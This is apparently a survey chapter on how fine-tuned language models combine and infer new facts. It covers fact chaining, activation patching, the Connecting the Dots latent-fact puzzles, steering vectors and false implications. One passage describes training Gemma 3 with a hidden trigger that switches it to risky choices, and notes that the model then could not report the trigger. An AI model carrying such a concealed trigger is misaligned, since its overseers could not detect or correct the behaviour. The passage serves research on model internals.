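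In the chaining task, the training facts were that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test asked which drug targets the proteins expressed in the embryo. In the intersection task, the training facts were that the protein ALB carries each of two drugs, and the test asked which protein carries both. The intersection task is easier because ALB was the answer to both training questions, so recalling either fact is enough.

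The table shows the range of accuracy across the six models. The "after patching" rows show accuracy after the researchers copied an internal state from one layer to another.

| Measure | Biomedical facts | Academic facts |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the single facts | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Chaining | 0.08–0.18 | 0.05–0.08 |
| Chaining after patching | 0.32–0.54 | 0.18–0.31 |
| Intersection | 0.77–0.87 | 0.93–0.98 |
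| Intersection after patching | 0.92–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |

Larger models did not close the gap, and teaching more facts at once tended to widen it.

### Moving a fact between layers

Researchers use activation patching to find out which internal states cause an answer. They copy a state from one place or run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. Dai and colleagues copied states within the same model and the same question, which they call self-patching:

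1. Give the fine-tuned model the combined question and find the tokens of the entity it starts from, here "embryo".
2. Save the model's internal state at those tokens after one layer, the source.
3. Run the question again and, at another layer, the target, replace the state at those tokens with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the answer is now correct.
5. Repeat for every pair of layers, and for the model as it stood after each pass through the training data.

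Patching adds no information from outside the model, since the patched state comes from the same question. If it produces the right answer, the model already had the information it needed, but in the wrong layer.

Before the model had memorised the facts, patching did not help. Once it had, copying the state from one layer to another gave the right answer for certain pairs of layers, although the model still failed without the patch. With more training, the layers in the working pairs became closer together. In successful cases, the source and target were eventually the same layer in some working pairs, which means that the model no longer needed the patch. In failed cases, this progress stopped early. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the loss being almost zero once the model can recall the facts, which leaves little to drive further change.

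Patching at the best layers raised chaining accuracy by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. The most useful states came from early or late layers and worked when moved to the middle layers, where the researchers believe the model does its multi-step reasoning. They conclude that fine-tuning stores new facts in layers where the model can recall them but cannot easily reason with them.

Controls support this. In the three Qwen models, copying a state from an unrelated fact raised chaining only to 0.15–0.19, compared with 0.44–0.54 for the correct state. In a test of different tokens, patching the entity succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 14% for a random token.

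The patched scores are an upper limit, because the researchers had to know the right answers to find the layers that worked best. Trying many pairs of layers can also produce right answers by chance, though the control with unrelated facts suggests that this accounts for only a small part of the gain. Moving a late state to a middle layer lets the model process it again, so some of the benefit may come from extra computation. Extra computation cannot explain why early states helped, since moving them to the middle skips layers. Even after patching, every model but one failed on about half or more of the chaining questions, and misplaced facts alone do not explain these failures.

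Asking larger models to reason step by step also narrowed the gap. In Dai and colleagues' tests of chaining, the smallest Qwen scored 0.13 with this prompt and 0.44 with patching, while the largest scored 0.39 and 0.50. On intersection questions, the same prompt made all three Qwen models much worse.

### Training the middle layers to hold the fact

Dai and colleagues then built the same transfer into training. Their method, layer-wise representation self-distillation, adds a second term to the usual loss:

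loss = − log P(answer | question) + λ · average over entity tokens of ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

Here h_mid is the model's internal state halfway through its layers, h_late is the state three-quarters of the way through, and λ sets the strength of the new term. Training adjusts only the middle state to match the late one. It uses no combined questions, and the finished model needs no patching.

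They tested this on two Qwen and two Llama models, with three runs of each. At the stronger setting, chaining accuracy nearly doubled in the Qwen models and rose by about a fifth in the Llama models, while recall of the single facts stayed as high as before. Chaining accuracy kept improving after the models had memorised the facts, when ordinary fine-tuning had stopped improving it. Applying the same term to the tokens before the entity, or to two late layers, brought little or no gain.

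If the two Qwen models began near their scores in the main biomedical test, 0.08 and 0.11, doubling those scores would still leave them wrong on about four questions in five. The result also seems to conflict with the experiment in which Balesni and colleagues trained the first fact into earlier layers of Llama 3 and the second into later ones, and saw no improvement. They controlled which weights learned each fact, whereas Dai and colleagues changed the internal state that the model forms when it reads the entity's name. This difference may explain why only one of the methods helped, but the studies also used different facts and models, and nobody has compared the methods directly.

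## Fine-tuning on scattered clues: facts that models infer

*Connecting the Dots* fine-tuned models on only indirect evidence of a new fact, such as distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The models could often name the city and answer questions that depended on knowing it. By contrast, models that memorise a new fact in fine-tuning often cannot combine it with another.

The researchers wanted to know whether censoring training data can keep a model from learning something dangerous. A developer might delete every statement of a fact about synthesising pathogens but leave hints in documents such as standard laboratory protocols. If a model combined those hints, it would still learn the fact, and the developer could not trace it to any single document. The researchers used five harmless puzzles to test whether models can combine hints in this way.

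### Five puzzles

In each puzzle, the latent value z feeds two processes, φ_T for training documents and φ_E for test questions:

d₁, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z)

Q ~ φ_E(z)

If z is "City 50337 is Paris", φ_T might produce distances from that city, and φ_E might produce questions about its local food. To answer the questions, the model also needs knowledge from pretraining that isn't in the clues, such as what people eat in France.

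| Puzzle | Latent fact | Training example | Test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | The distance from City 50337 to Sydney is 16,900 km | Which country is City 50337 in? |
| Coins | The coin KLS lands heads 70% of the time | A program flips KLS and prints "H" | Is KLS more likely to land heads? |
| Functions | f divides by 3 and rounds down | A program prints f(19), which is 6 | What does f compute? |
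| Mixture of functions | The outputs come from either x − 1 or 3x | 76 gives 75, 45 gives 44, −19 gives −20 | Which functions could have produced these outputs? |
| Parity | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | A program prints the remainder of X2 + X3 + X1 after division by 2, which is 1 | What is the value of X2? |

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and wrote each kind of document in many wordings or programming styles. Most of the puzzles used meaningless labels, such as random letters, for the things the models had to identify. With one exception in the functions puzzle, the training data never included the kinds of question used in the tests.

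For most tests, the researchers compared a model's score with how often it gave the same answer about other items:

score = average over items i of P(right answer for i | question about i)

baseline = average over items i of P(right answer for i | question about a random item)

A model that always gives one of nineteen valid definitions but cannot tell the functions apart would score 1/19, about 5%, on both measures. For multiple-choice questions about cities, the baseline was the model's score before fine-tuning, since a model may choose Paris over Luxembourg just because Paris is better known.

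### Finding Paris from distances

The locations puzzle used five well-known cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), each with a random five-digit code. In a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, the researchers told the model that it worked for a GPS company that encodes real cities. The model therefore had to infer only which city each code stood for.

The researchers paired each coded city with 500 known cities. For each pair, they wrote one question about distance and one about compass direction, each in five phrasings, which gives 5,000 examples per code. Comparisons among the coded cities added 45 more per code, for a total of 25,225. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the coded one, since nearby cities would have made the task too easy. The researchers also added up to 200 km of random error to each distance so that it would not match a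 figure from pretraining.

No single example identifies the city. A distance of 16,900 km from Sydney puts it on a circle around Sydney. A distance from Santiago gives a second circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance can show which point is the city. Someone with a globe could find the city from a few examples, but the model saw these examples in separate documents and was trained only to predict the next distance or direction.

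After one pass through the data, the ten GPT-3.5 models predicted distances to other faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. When asked for the city's name, they were right 56% of the time on average, not counting refusals, compared with 20% for guessing among the five coded cities. They did this without written reasoning or any of the distances in the prompt.

The models also gave the correct answer an average probability of 57% when asked which of five foods people commonly eat in the coded city. The four wrong foods came from neighbouring countries, so for Paris the model had to choose boeuf bourguignon over dishes such as beef Wellington. This question combines an inferred fact (the code stands for Paris) with facts about France from pretraining. In the experiment about people's favourite programming languages, Llama 3 had some success at combining a new fact with an old one,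 again with the new fact first.

However, the models were worse at predicting distances below 2,000 km, probably because training had included none that short. They could use a fact learned in fine-tuning to answer questions about food, but they predicted distances less well outside the training range.

Using famous cities also helped. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even though the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The researchers attribute this to a strong bias toward well-known places from pretraining. The clues may therefore have helped the model choose among a few likely cities more than calculate a position.

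### Nineteen hidden functions

In the functions puzzle, each of 19 simple functions had a random six-letter name. A typical training example was a short Python program that applied a function to a whole number from −99 to 98 and printed the result, which the model had to predict. About half of the 96,000 examples were of this kind, or around 13 for each combination of function and input. The other half combined functions, or added or subtracted a number, but used only eight of the 19.

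The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 to define each function in Python and ran its code to check the definition. The models could define most of the simple functions but struggled with more complicated ones that multiply a number and then add to it. They could in principle have memorised the 3,762 input-output pairs during training, but this alone would not have let them write definitions, so they must have learned something more general about at least some functions.

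Some results are hard to explain. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but never defined x + 5 correctly. They often wrote x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, which suggests that they had learned the type of function but could not state the exact number. Sometimes a function's random name affected the answer. The researchers also warn that results for individual functions are noisy.

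The models might have recognised these functions because pretraining included many examples of them. To check, the researchers tested functions that add or subtract a random number up to 1,000, which are less common in ordinary text. The models still did well, even on x + 883, which may never have appeared in pretraining, although they could already do addition.

The models were much worse at using two inferred functions together. The test used nine of the eleven functions that had appeared only on their own in training, excluding the two that output true or false. The models beat the baseline by 6% when applying one function to the output of another, and by 20% when adding or subtracting two outputs. Even these small gains required training on examples that combined the other eight functions, because the task was too hard without them. Balesni and colleagues had also trained models on combined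 questions, but the models' direct answers about new pairs of facts stayed at chance.

### Running a function backwards

Although training always gave the input first, the models could often work out an input from an output. For example, if a function subtracts 1 and its output is −76, the input is −75. This result differs sharply from the reversal curse.

The researchers suggest two reasons. The model has to learn a simple function instead of an arbitrary link between two new names, and it can use what it learned about inverse functions in pretraining. A model that has worked out that a function subtracts 1 also knows how to undo it, but it can't work out the name Uriah Hawthorne from the title *Abyssal Melodies*. This explanation is a plausible hypothesis. A stronger test would pair numbers at random, in which case the hypothesis predicts that models should fail because they have no rule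 to invert.

Other tests in the study also seem to show reversal, but they are less informative. The models could identify which of five coded cities was in France, for example, but the question listed the codes. A model could go from each code to its country, the direction used in training, and choose the match. Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice questions about celebrities allowed the same shortcut. In the locations tests, the model never had to produce the code for Paris without options, so these tests do not show whether the reversal curse would affect an inferred link between a code and a city.

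### Coins without a stated bias

The coin puzzle tested whether models can infer a probability. Of four coins with meaningless three-letter names, two were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails equally strongly. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time in the training data for half the models, and 80% of the time for the other half. Each document gave the result of one flip, so models could infer the bias only from how often each result appeared across the data.

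One test question was whether a coin had landed heads 70 or 80 times out of 100. The researchers calculated that telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin correctly 90% of the time takes at least 122 flips. All the models preferred 80, but those trained on the 80% coins preferred it more strongly. From this difference, the researchers could tell which bias a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

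The models had therefore retained information from many separate flips, even though they often gave the wrong answer. They may have erred partly because they learned the wrong probabilities. In training, they came to predict heads about 97% of the time for an 80% coin and 82% for a 70% coin. For the 70% coin, 80 is therefore closer than 70 to the learned probability. But scoring the answers against these learned probabilities gave inconclusive results. The researchers do not know why the models exaggerated the bias.

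The models were better at practical questions about the coins. In one, they had to bet either 25 or 75 on heads to win as much as possible over many rounds. GPT-4 did very well on such questions and could also tell biased coins from fair ones. GPT-3.5 could often tell which side a biased coin favored but failed to tell biased coins from fair ones.

### Functions without names

A label like "City 50337" may help a model by giving it something to attach the inferred fact to. The mixture puzzle had no such label. For each fine-tuning run, the researchers chose two of five functions. Each document gave three inputs and their outputs from one of the two, without naming the function or mentioning that there were two.

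GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. It did much worse when asked to pick the two functions from a list, although it still beat the baseline. So a model can do well on the training task without being able to state the pattern behind it.

The models also did better than the baseline when asked how many functions there were. This result is less convincing because the right answer was two in every run, so the researchers used the untrained model as the baseline instead of comparing models trained on different numbers of functions. The test also kept a cue from training, because the researchers first showed the model a training-style prompt with the answers blanked out. They acknowledge that the model may have attached the information to that format.

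### Parity

In the parity puzzle, eight variables each had the value 0 or 1. Each training example gave 1 if the sum of four to six of them was odd and 0 if it was even. If X1 + X2 + X3 is odd, for example, either exactly one of the variables is 1 or all three are. The model has to combine many such results to find each variable's value. Researchers have long studied this as a hard learning problem.

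When asked directly for the values, GPT-3.5 gave the correct ones an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also use the values in new programs, such as one that prints "Song" if a variable is 1 and "Fox" otherwise. For some of these tests, the researchers had to add worked examples with other variables to the prompt, because training only on 0s and 1s had made the models worse at giving other kinds of answer.

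The model did not always have to combine documents, because some training examples determined a variable's value on their own. The researchers picked the variables with replacement, so the same one could appear twice in a sum and cancel out. For example, X1 + X2 + X1 + X2 + X3 always has the same remainder as X3. By a simple count, which the researchers do not give, about 18% of the sums with five terms reduce to a single variable in this way. To use these examples, the model still had to recognise the cancellation.

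### The same clues in the prompt

A model might pass these tests without having inferred anything during training. It could memorise the distances for City 50337 and work out the answer from them only when asked about the city. To see how plausible this is, the researchers gave GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning, up to 200 relevant training examples in the prompt and asked it the same questions, without letting it write out its reasoning.

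With the examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 did worse on all five puzzles than it did after fine-tuning. It essentially failed on locations, coins and parity, although it beat the baseline on both function puzzles. Going from 10 examples to 200 made little difference. If GPT-3.5 cannot identify Paris when the distances are in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so by recalling them and then solving the puzzle before producing its first word. The researchers conclude that the models probably inferred the latent facts during fine-tuning.

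This argument works by elimination, and the comparison between fine-tuning and prompting was unequal. Fine-tuning used thousands of examples for each question, while the researchers made no special effort to find better prompts. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, did better than GPT-3.5 with the distances in the prompt but still did not match the fine-tuned models. A model that could reason in writing might also do much better, since finding a city from 200 distances mostly takes patient calculation.

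These results are the opposite of those for facts stated outright. Gemini 1.5 Flash was better at reversing facts and completing syllogisms when the documents were in its prompt than after it was fine-tuned on them. Those questions depended on one or two statements, which a model can look up in its prompt. Each scattered clue gives very little information, but fine-tuning can build up the evidence over thousands of small changes to the weights.

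More direct evidence that inference can happen during training comes from much smaller models. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers from scratch on the codes of 5,075 real cities and the answers to geometric questions about them, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The models never saw coordinates, but for most tasks, a linear probe could recover each city's approximate position from a model's internal state. When Park trained a model on angles, the positions started to become readable slightly before its accuracy improved. The internal map changed little after about the first 15% of training, while accuracy kept rising.

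### Larger models and open models

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the test questions for all four puzzles the researchers gave it. They left out the functions puzzle because of the cost. On locations, GPT-4 had also learned the training task better, with an error of about 180 km compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5. On the other three, it was no better at the training task, so its advantage on the test questions did not come from fitting the training data more closely. But the comparison involves only two models, which OpenAI may have built or fine-tuned differently, so the researchers do not draw firm conclusions about scale.

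They also repeated the parity puzzle on Llama 3, and both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions beat the baseline. The smaller model was better at stating the values, while the larger one was better at using them in some kinds of program. The Llama models were trained on 384,000 examples, twelve times as many as GPT-3.5, so their success is weak evidence of how efficiently they learn.

A later test shows how much the result can depend on the fine-tuning method. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the locations and functions puzzles on the open 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They used LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The model showed almost no sign of having inferred the latent facts when they added these weights to every layer, but when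 they added them to a single layer, it could often answer questions about the function 3x + 2 and had some success with Tokyo in the locations puzzle.

Wang and colleagues think training one layer works better because it changes far fewer weights, so the model is less likely to overfit, that is, to learn the training examples too specifically. A model that fails after ordinary fine-tuning may therefore still be able to make the inference, but the ability may not show up unless someone looks for the right settings. Wang and colleagues tried many layers and reported the best one for each puzzle, so their highest scores are somewhat optimistic. They also counted an answer as correct if its first token was right, which is an easier test than writing a full definition.

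The evidence for this ability on these puzzles therefore comes from OpenAI models of 2023 and early 2024, and from open models that were far from the frontier even when they were released. It shows that several kinds of model can infer simple latent facts, sometimes unreliably, but not how well the frontier models of 2026 would do or whether the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 continued.

The puzzles are also much easier than the case that motivated them, in which a model infers a dangerous fact from hints in its pretraining data. Each fine-tuning set was built from thousands of examples that all bore on a few latent facts. Hints in pretraining data would be rarer and mixed with much irrelevant text, though the researchers note that the greater variety of that data might help the model make the inference. In 2024 they thought the models they tested were unlikely to make inferences complex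 enough to matter for safety.

### Cities that do not exist

In the locations puzzle, the answer was always a city the model already knew. Park tested a model on cities it did not know. He first trained it on all seven geometric tasks, then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, which he called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the model on one task at a time. The fine-tuning data also included the original cities, so that the model would not forget them, and a few examples of the other tasks.

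When the model learned about Atlantis from distances, it could use the new cities only in questions about distance, even though distances contain enough information to place each city on the map. When it learned about the cities from angles, it could also use them in the other tasks to a significant degree. Park also fine-tuned on several tasks at once, and including certain tasks made the model worse at fitting the new cities into its existing map.

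This seems to conflict with the locations puzzle, where training on distances and directions let GPT-3.5 answer questions about food. One possible reason is that GPT-3.5 only had to connect a code to Paris, a city it had already learned a lot about, while Park's model had to form a representation of each new city. But the two models also differ greatly in size and training, and GPT-3.5 had directions as well as distances. Researchers could separate these explanations by fine-tuning a large language model on distances from an invented island and then asking it which known cities are closest to the island.

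## Theory and model internals: why inferred facts reach new questions

A model that has identified City 50337 as Paris can answer questions about the city's food because it learned about Paris in pretraining. Fine-tuning may only have to connect the new label to that knowledge. Researchers have looked for this connection inside fine-tuned models, in mathematical analyses of very small transformers, and in experiments that control what a model learns first. Most results support the idea, but the same process also produces false conclusions, and a small transformer with no earlier knowledge can form such connections too.

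### One vector toward a concept

A transformer represents each token of a prompt as a long list of numbers, the model's internal state for that token. Researchers can shift the model's behaviour by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of the same length, to this state. Wang and colleagues got Gemma 3 to infer hidden functions and cities by training a single layer, and found that this training mostly amounted to adding a steering vector.

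The weights that LoRA trains form two small matrices, A and B. If W is the layer's original weights and x is the state entering the layer, then, apart from a scaling constant, the output is

W x + B A x with LoRA

W x + v with a steering vector v

The LoRA term depends on x, so it could add a different vector for every token and topic. The researchers recorded the vectors it added at forty tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. They compared every pair of these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for opposite vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. Ignoring the sign, almost every pair scored close to 1, so LoRA was moving the state along a single line, even in the unrelated passage.

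The researchers then tested whether movement along this line was enough for the inference. They averaged the vectors that LoRA had added and used the average as a steering vector in place of the LoRA weights. The model could still infer the function 3x + 2, though less reliably. Steering vectors trained directly, without LoRA, did at least as well as LoRA on the functions, locations and risk tasks.

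For functions and cities, they added the directly trained vector only at the tokens of the code name. A single vector added at every token could not distinguish between several hidden cities. The models in *Connecting the Dots* learned five cities or nineteen functions at once, so they would have needed a different vector for each name.

In the risk task, the training examples showed the model always choosing the safer of two options but did not label which was safer. The researchers translated the vector LoRA learned into words by passing it through the model's output layer. The ten highest-scoring tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also the unrelated word "clarinet". The same method produced only meaningless fragments for the Tokyo vector.

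Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already has a representation of each concept, which it uses for many tasks, and that training finds a vector pointing toward it. In the simplest version of this idea, the vector for a function that divides by four would be the model's usual state for "divide_by_four" minus its state for the function's code name. This constructed vector works in the early layers, but the vectors that training found had little similarity to it. Five training runs on the same function also produced considerably different vectors. There is therefore good evidence that one vector can be enough, but weaker evidence that training finds the model's own representation of the concept.

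### A conditional habit from a constant vector

A constant vector can make a model behave in two different ways, depending on the prompt. The researchers trained Gemma 3 to choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe options otherwise. Although they always added the same vector to the last token, the model chose correctly in almost all new examples of the kind used in training.

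In attention, the model compares each token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to decide where to copy information from. The researchers suggest that the vector may change the last token's query so that it picks up information from the trigger whenever there is one. They found that the trigger stopped working when they restored the last token's original queries in every layer, but they call this evidence preliminary.

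The result shows that a steering vector can produce conditional behaviour, but not that it can support inference about that behaviour. When asked whether it had such a trigger, the model did worse than before training. LoRA fine-tuning also failed this test, so we can't tell from it whether some inferences need more than a steering vector. All these experiments used one model.

### True and false implications

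The steering account assumes that the model already has the right concept. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, found that models also connect unrelated concepts. For example, a model that learns that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris, is likely to conclude that Raul speaks French. If it learns instead that Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, it may conclude that Raul codes in Java.

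The researchers tested this on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each dataset paired five facts, such as cities, with five implications, such as languages. The researchers trained the models on the fact for every invented person but the implication for only a fifth of them, then tested the models on the remaining implications. The table shows the average rank of the right answer among all the facts and implications, where 0 means the model ranked it first.

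| Facts and implications | Real connection? | Average rank, range across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and their languages | Yes | 0.00–0.13 |
| Cities and wrong languages | No | 0.19–4.55 |
| Countries and programming languages | No | 0.15–3.63 |
| Professions and colours | No | 0.82–1.84 |
| Sports and music | No | 0.17–1.28 |

Random guessing among ten candidates gives an average rank of 4.5. A fairer baseline, which the researchers do not give, is a model that has learned only the type of answer, such as a colour. Its average rank would be 2. By that baseline, most of the models learned most of the false connections, but OLMo learned little about professions and colours (1.84). Qwen did no better than random guessing on wrong languages (4.55), though its score varied greatly between runs.

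The researchers think the models did best on real languages because the new facts agreed with what they had learned in pretraining. But the false connections cannot have come from pretraining, and the models learned them from as few as four people per pairing.

### A table with a missing cell

Huang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no pretraining. Its input is a person and a relation, such as "lives in" or "speaks". If the model pays equal attention to both, each possible answer gets the score

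score(answer) = W(answer, person) + W(answer, relation)

where W is a table of learned weights. The relation's weight can favour languages over cities, but only the person's weight can favour French over Japanese.

The researchers trained one version that learned the table W directly and another that learned two matrices whose product is W, as an ordinary transformer does. Both versions can represent exactly the same tables. The training data covered 80 people and 20 city–language pairs, and gave the language of only one of the four people in each city. Both versions learned the training data perfectly, but only the product version gave the right languages for the other three.

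Many tables fit the training data, and training tends toward the smallest one. When the table is learned directly, its size is the sum of its squared entries. When it is learned as a product of two matrices, training keeps the entries of those matrices small, which favours tables with a low nuclear norm (the sum of the table's singular values). This norm tends to be low when a few repeated patterns account for the whole table.

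A simplified example with two people shows the difference. Each cell gives how strongly a person's name favours one answer over the alternative, and training requires a value of at least 1 in every cell except Raul's language.

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris over Tokyo | 1 | 1 |
| French over Japanese | 1 | ? |

If the model learns the table directly, the sum of squares is 3 + ?², which is smallest when the missing cell is 0. The model then has no preference about Raul's language.

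The product version can instead give each person and each row a number and multiply them. If all four numbers are 1, every cell is 1, including the missing one, and half the sum of the four squares is 2, the table's nuclear norm. Keeping the missing cell at 0 requires a second number for each person and row, and the lowest possible total is then √5, or about 2.24. Training favors the smaller total, so it fills in the missing cell, which means that Raul speaks French. The calculation would be the same with Java in place of French.

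The researchers prove a more general version. For a person whose language is missing, the right answer beats any other by at least

min(√(people with both facts ÷ people with only a city), 1)

counted for each city. This is above zero even if only one person per city has a known language, which fits the finding that large models learn such connections from few examples.

The proof for the product version covers a single layer with fixed attention. It also requires that training include both the city and the language for some people, so it does not explain the locations puzzle, where no training example connected a coded city with food. It does not cover reversed questions either, because the model never has to produce a person's name.

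The work also raises a doubt about an earlier proof, by some of the same researchers, that a one-layer transformer cannot reverse a fact. That proof used a single combined table, a common simplification that Huang and colleagues warn can change what a model learns. Larger transformers also failed to reverse facts in experiments, so the evidence for the failure does not depend on the proof.

### How pretraining prepares a model for new facts

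A pretrained model can draw some conclusions about a new person without seeing similar examples in fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", it can say that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, attribute this to three groups of components that work together:

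- Informative components store the new link from John Doe to Tokyo as changes to their weights.
- Upstream components read the question and pass a representation of John Doe to the informative components.
- Downstream components take Tokyo and produce Japanese.

The researchers located these groups in the open model OLMo-7b. To find the informative components, for example, they gave one component of the original model its fine-tuned weights and estimated how much this helped the model answer correctly. The link from John Doe to Tokyo was mainly in the early and middle layers, at the tokens of his name. The step from Tokyo to Japanese took place in later layers, at the end of the question.

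They also taught the model facts needed for the second step of a chain of reasoning. They trained it on the fact that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, then asked for the mayor of the city that contains Sensoji temple. The model had learned in pretraining that the temple is in Tokyo, but it needed the new fact to get from Tokyo to John Doe.

To check which layers each kind of fact has to be in, the researchers froze some layers during fine-tuning. The table shows the average rank of the right answer to the combined question, where 0 is best. In every row but the last, the model learned the individual facts perfectly.

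| Layers frozen during fine-tuning | New fact first (John Doe → Tokyo → Japanese) | New fact second (Sensoji → Tokyo → John Doe) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

A model can therefore recall a fact perfectly from either part of the network, but the conclusions it can draw depend on where the fact is stored. This agrees with *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, which moved selected weights from a fine-tuned model into its pretrained original. It describes two pathways for retrieving new facts, one active while the model processes an entity's name and the other at the last token before the answer. Retrieval requires both pathways for some facts and only one for others.

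The Scala experiments with Llama 3 left open whether a model can use a new fact as the second step in a chain. OLMo-7b could to some extent, and did better when fine-tuning changed only the late layers. But the test only ranks a fixed set of answers, so a good rank does not mean the model would produce the right name unprompted.

### Facts before their implications

Feng and colleagues propose that a model learns to use facts in this way when its pretraining data includes a consequence of a fact it already knows. Suppose the model has learned where John Doe lives and then reads what language people in his city speak. It can memorise the new statement or learn to derive it from the stored fact. If it reads the statements in the opposite order, it can only memorise the one about language, because it hasn't yet learned the fact needed to derive it.

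To test this, the researchers invented a connection between cities and animals. If "John Doe dax Tokyo", then "John Doe wug the tiger", and anyone else who "dax" Tokyo also "wug" the tiger. They continued training pretrained models on such pairs, with all the "dax" facts first, all the "wug" facts first, or both mixed together. They then fine-tuned the models on "dax" facts about new people and asked which animals those people "wug".

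The models learned all the training statements whatever the order, but those that saw the "wug" statements first were much worse at inferring animals for new people. The researchers showed the same effect in OLMo, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2. Models trained on the "wug" statements first could still make a few of these inferences, and the researchers cannot explain why.

This experiment goes beyond Huang and colleagues' theory. Their proof describes where training ends up when the model keeps training on all the data together, so it doesn't cover the effect of the order in which the model sees the data.

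In a second experiment, the researchers tried to transfer the ability from one set of weights to another. They took a model trained on the "dax" facts, trained it further on the "wug" statements and recorded how its weights changed. They then added this change to another copy of the original model, which had learned "dax" facts that assigned different cities to the same people:

new weights = weights after the different facts + (weights after facts and implications − weights after facts only)

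Adding the change improved the average rank of the animals that matched the new cities from 9.13 to 1.13. If the change contained only memorised animals, the combined model should have given the old ones. As a control, the researchers added the change from a model trained only on the "wug" statements, and the rank was still 8.38. The change had therefore transferred the step from a city to its animal. It had also transferred some memorised pairs, since the combined model ranked the old animals at 3.30 on average, well above chance.

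These experiments test most directly where the ability comes from, because the researchers controlled when the model learned each part. But the researchers imitated pretraining by adding a short training phase to finished models, and did not examine ordinary pretraining. The inference also appeared only at certain learning rates.

### Active and inert facts

A model might know two relations equally well but be able to build on only one of them. Mehri and Schütze call facts that support further learning "active" and facts that a model can only recall "inert". They tested whether active relations are the ones that are easy to read from the model's internal states before fine-tuning.

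Their method builds a new relation from one the model already knows:

1. Take a known relation, such as the one from places to continents. Paris and Munich go to Europe, and Tokyo goes to Asia.
2. Give each continent a random animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia.
3. Fine-tune the model on some of the resulting pairs, such as Paris → crab and Tokyo → zebra, without mentioning continents.
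4. Ask for the animal that belongs to a place left out of training, such as Munich.

The right answer for Munich is the crab, and the model can find it only by using what Munich and Paris have in common. To avoid teaching false facts about the world, the researchers presented the pairs as emblems in an invented novel. Each pair appeared in four wordings, and the test used a fifth.

Before any fine-tuning, the researchers trained a linear probe to read the continent from the model's internal state at the place name. They measured how linearly readable the relation is by taking the probe's accuracy on unseen places and subtracting the accuracy of always guessing the most common continent. They repeated this for 70 relations, including companies and their headquarters and towns and their elevation, in eleven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

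Every model gave better answers about the places or other subjects left out of fine-tuning when the relation was more readable, with a linear correlation of 0.87 to 0.92. Recall accuracy for the original relation was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. After the researchers controlled for recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects occur in an open collection of pretraining text, readability still had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.82. In the one model tested with labels from thirteen categories other than animals, the result barely changed.

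The wrong answers provide further evidence. If a model says "zebra" for Munich, it has in effect placed Munich in Asia. Of the fine-tuned models' mistakes, 21.5% matched one of the probe's top three answers, after dividing the credit for mistakes that had several possible explanations. When the researchers shuffled each model's mistakes at random, 8.8% matched. For the original model's top three answers when asked directly, the match rate was 11.5% before shuffling and 7.3% after.

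This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not test whether making a relation more readable helps the model build on it. The test also favours a linear probe, because fine-tuning teaches the model to sort places into groups and the probe measures how easily a simple classifier can do almost the same thing. Readability may be a poorer predictor for tasks that combine facts in a chain.

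### How far the accounts agree

All this work fits the claim that models apply new training to new questions when it can reuse structure they already have. This claim would also explain why GPT-3.5 could use a code for Paris more widely than Park's small transformer could use the invented cities of Atlantis.

But earlier structure is not strictly necessary. Huang and colleagues' one-layer transformer started with no knowledge and still learned to connect cities with languages in the training run that taught it the facts. Earlier structure plausibly still helps larger models, since the five models in their experiments learned false connections less reliably than real ones.

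Earlier structure helps only if the new fact is stored where that structure can use it. GPT-3 could reverse a statement in its prompt, so it had some way of handling inverse relations, but it could not reverse the same kind of statement after learning it in fine-tuning. This may be why separately stored directions and the Knowing–Using Gap stop so many inferences. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this requirement for facts from pretraining. In the paper's model, fine-tuning on some facts makes others available only if the examples cover enough of the combinations of relation and wording that pretraining used to store the others. Otherwise, the facts remain in the weights but the model cannot retrieve them in the new format.

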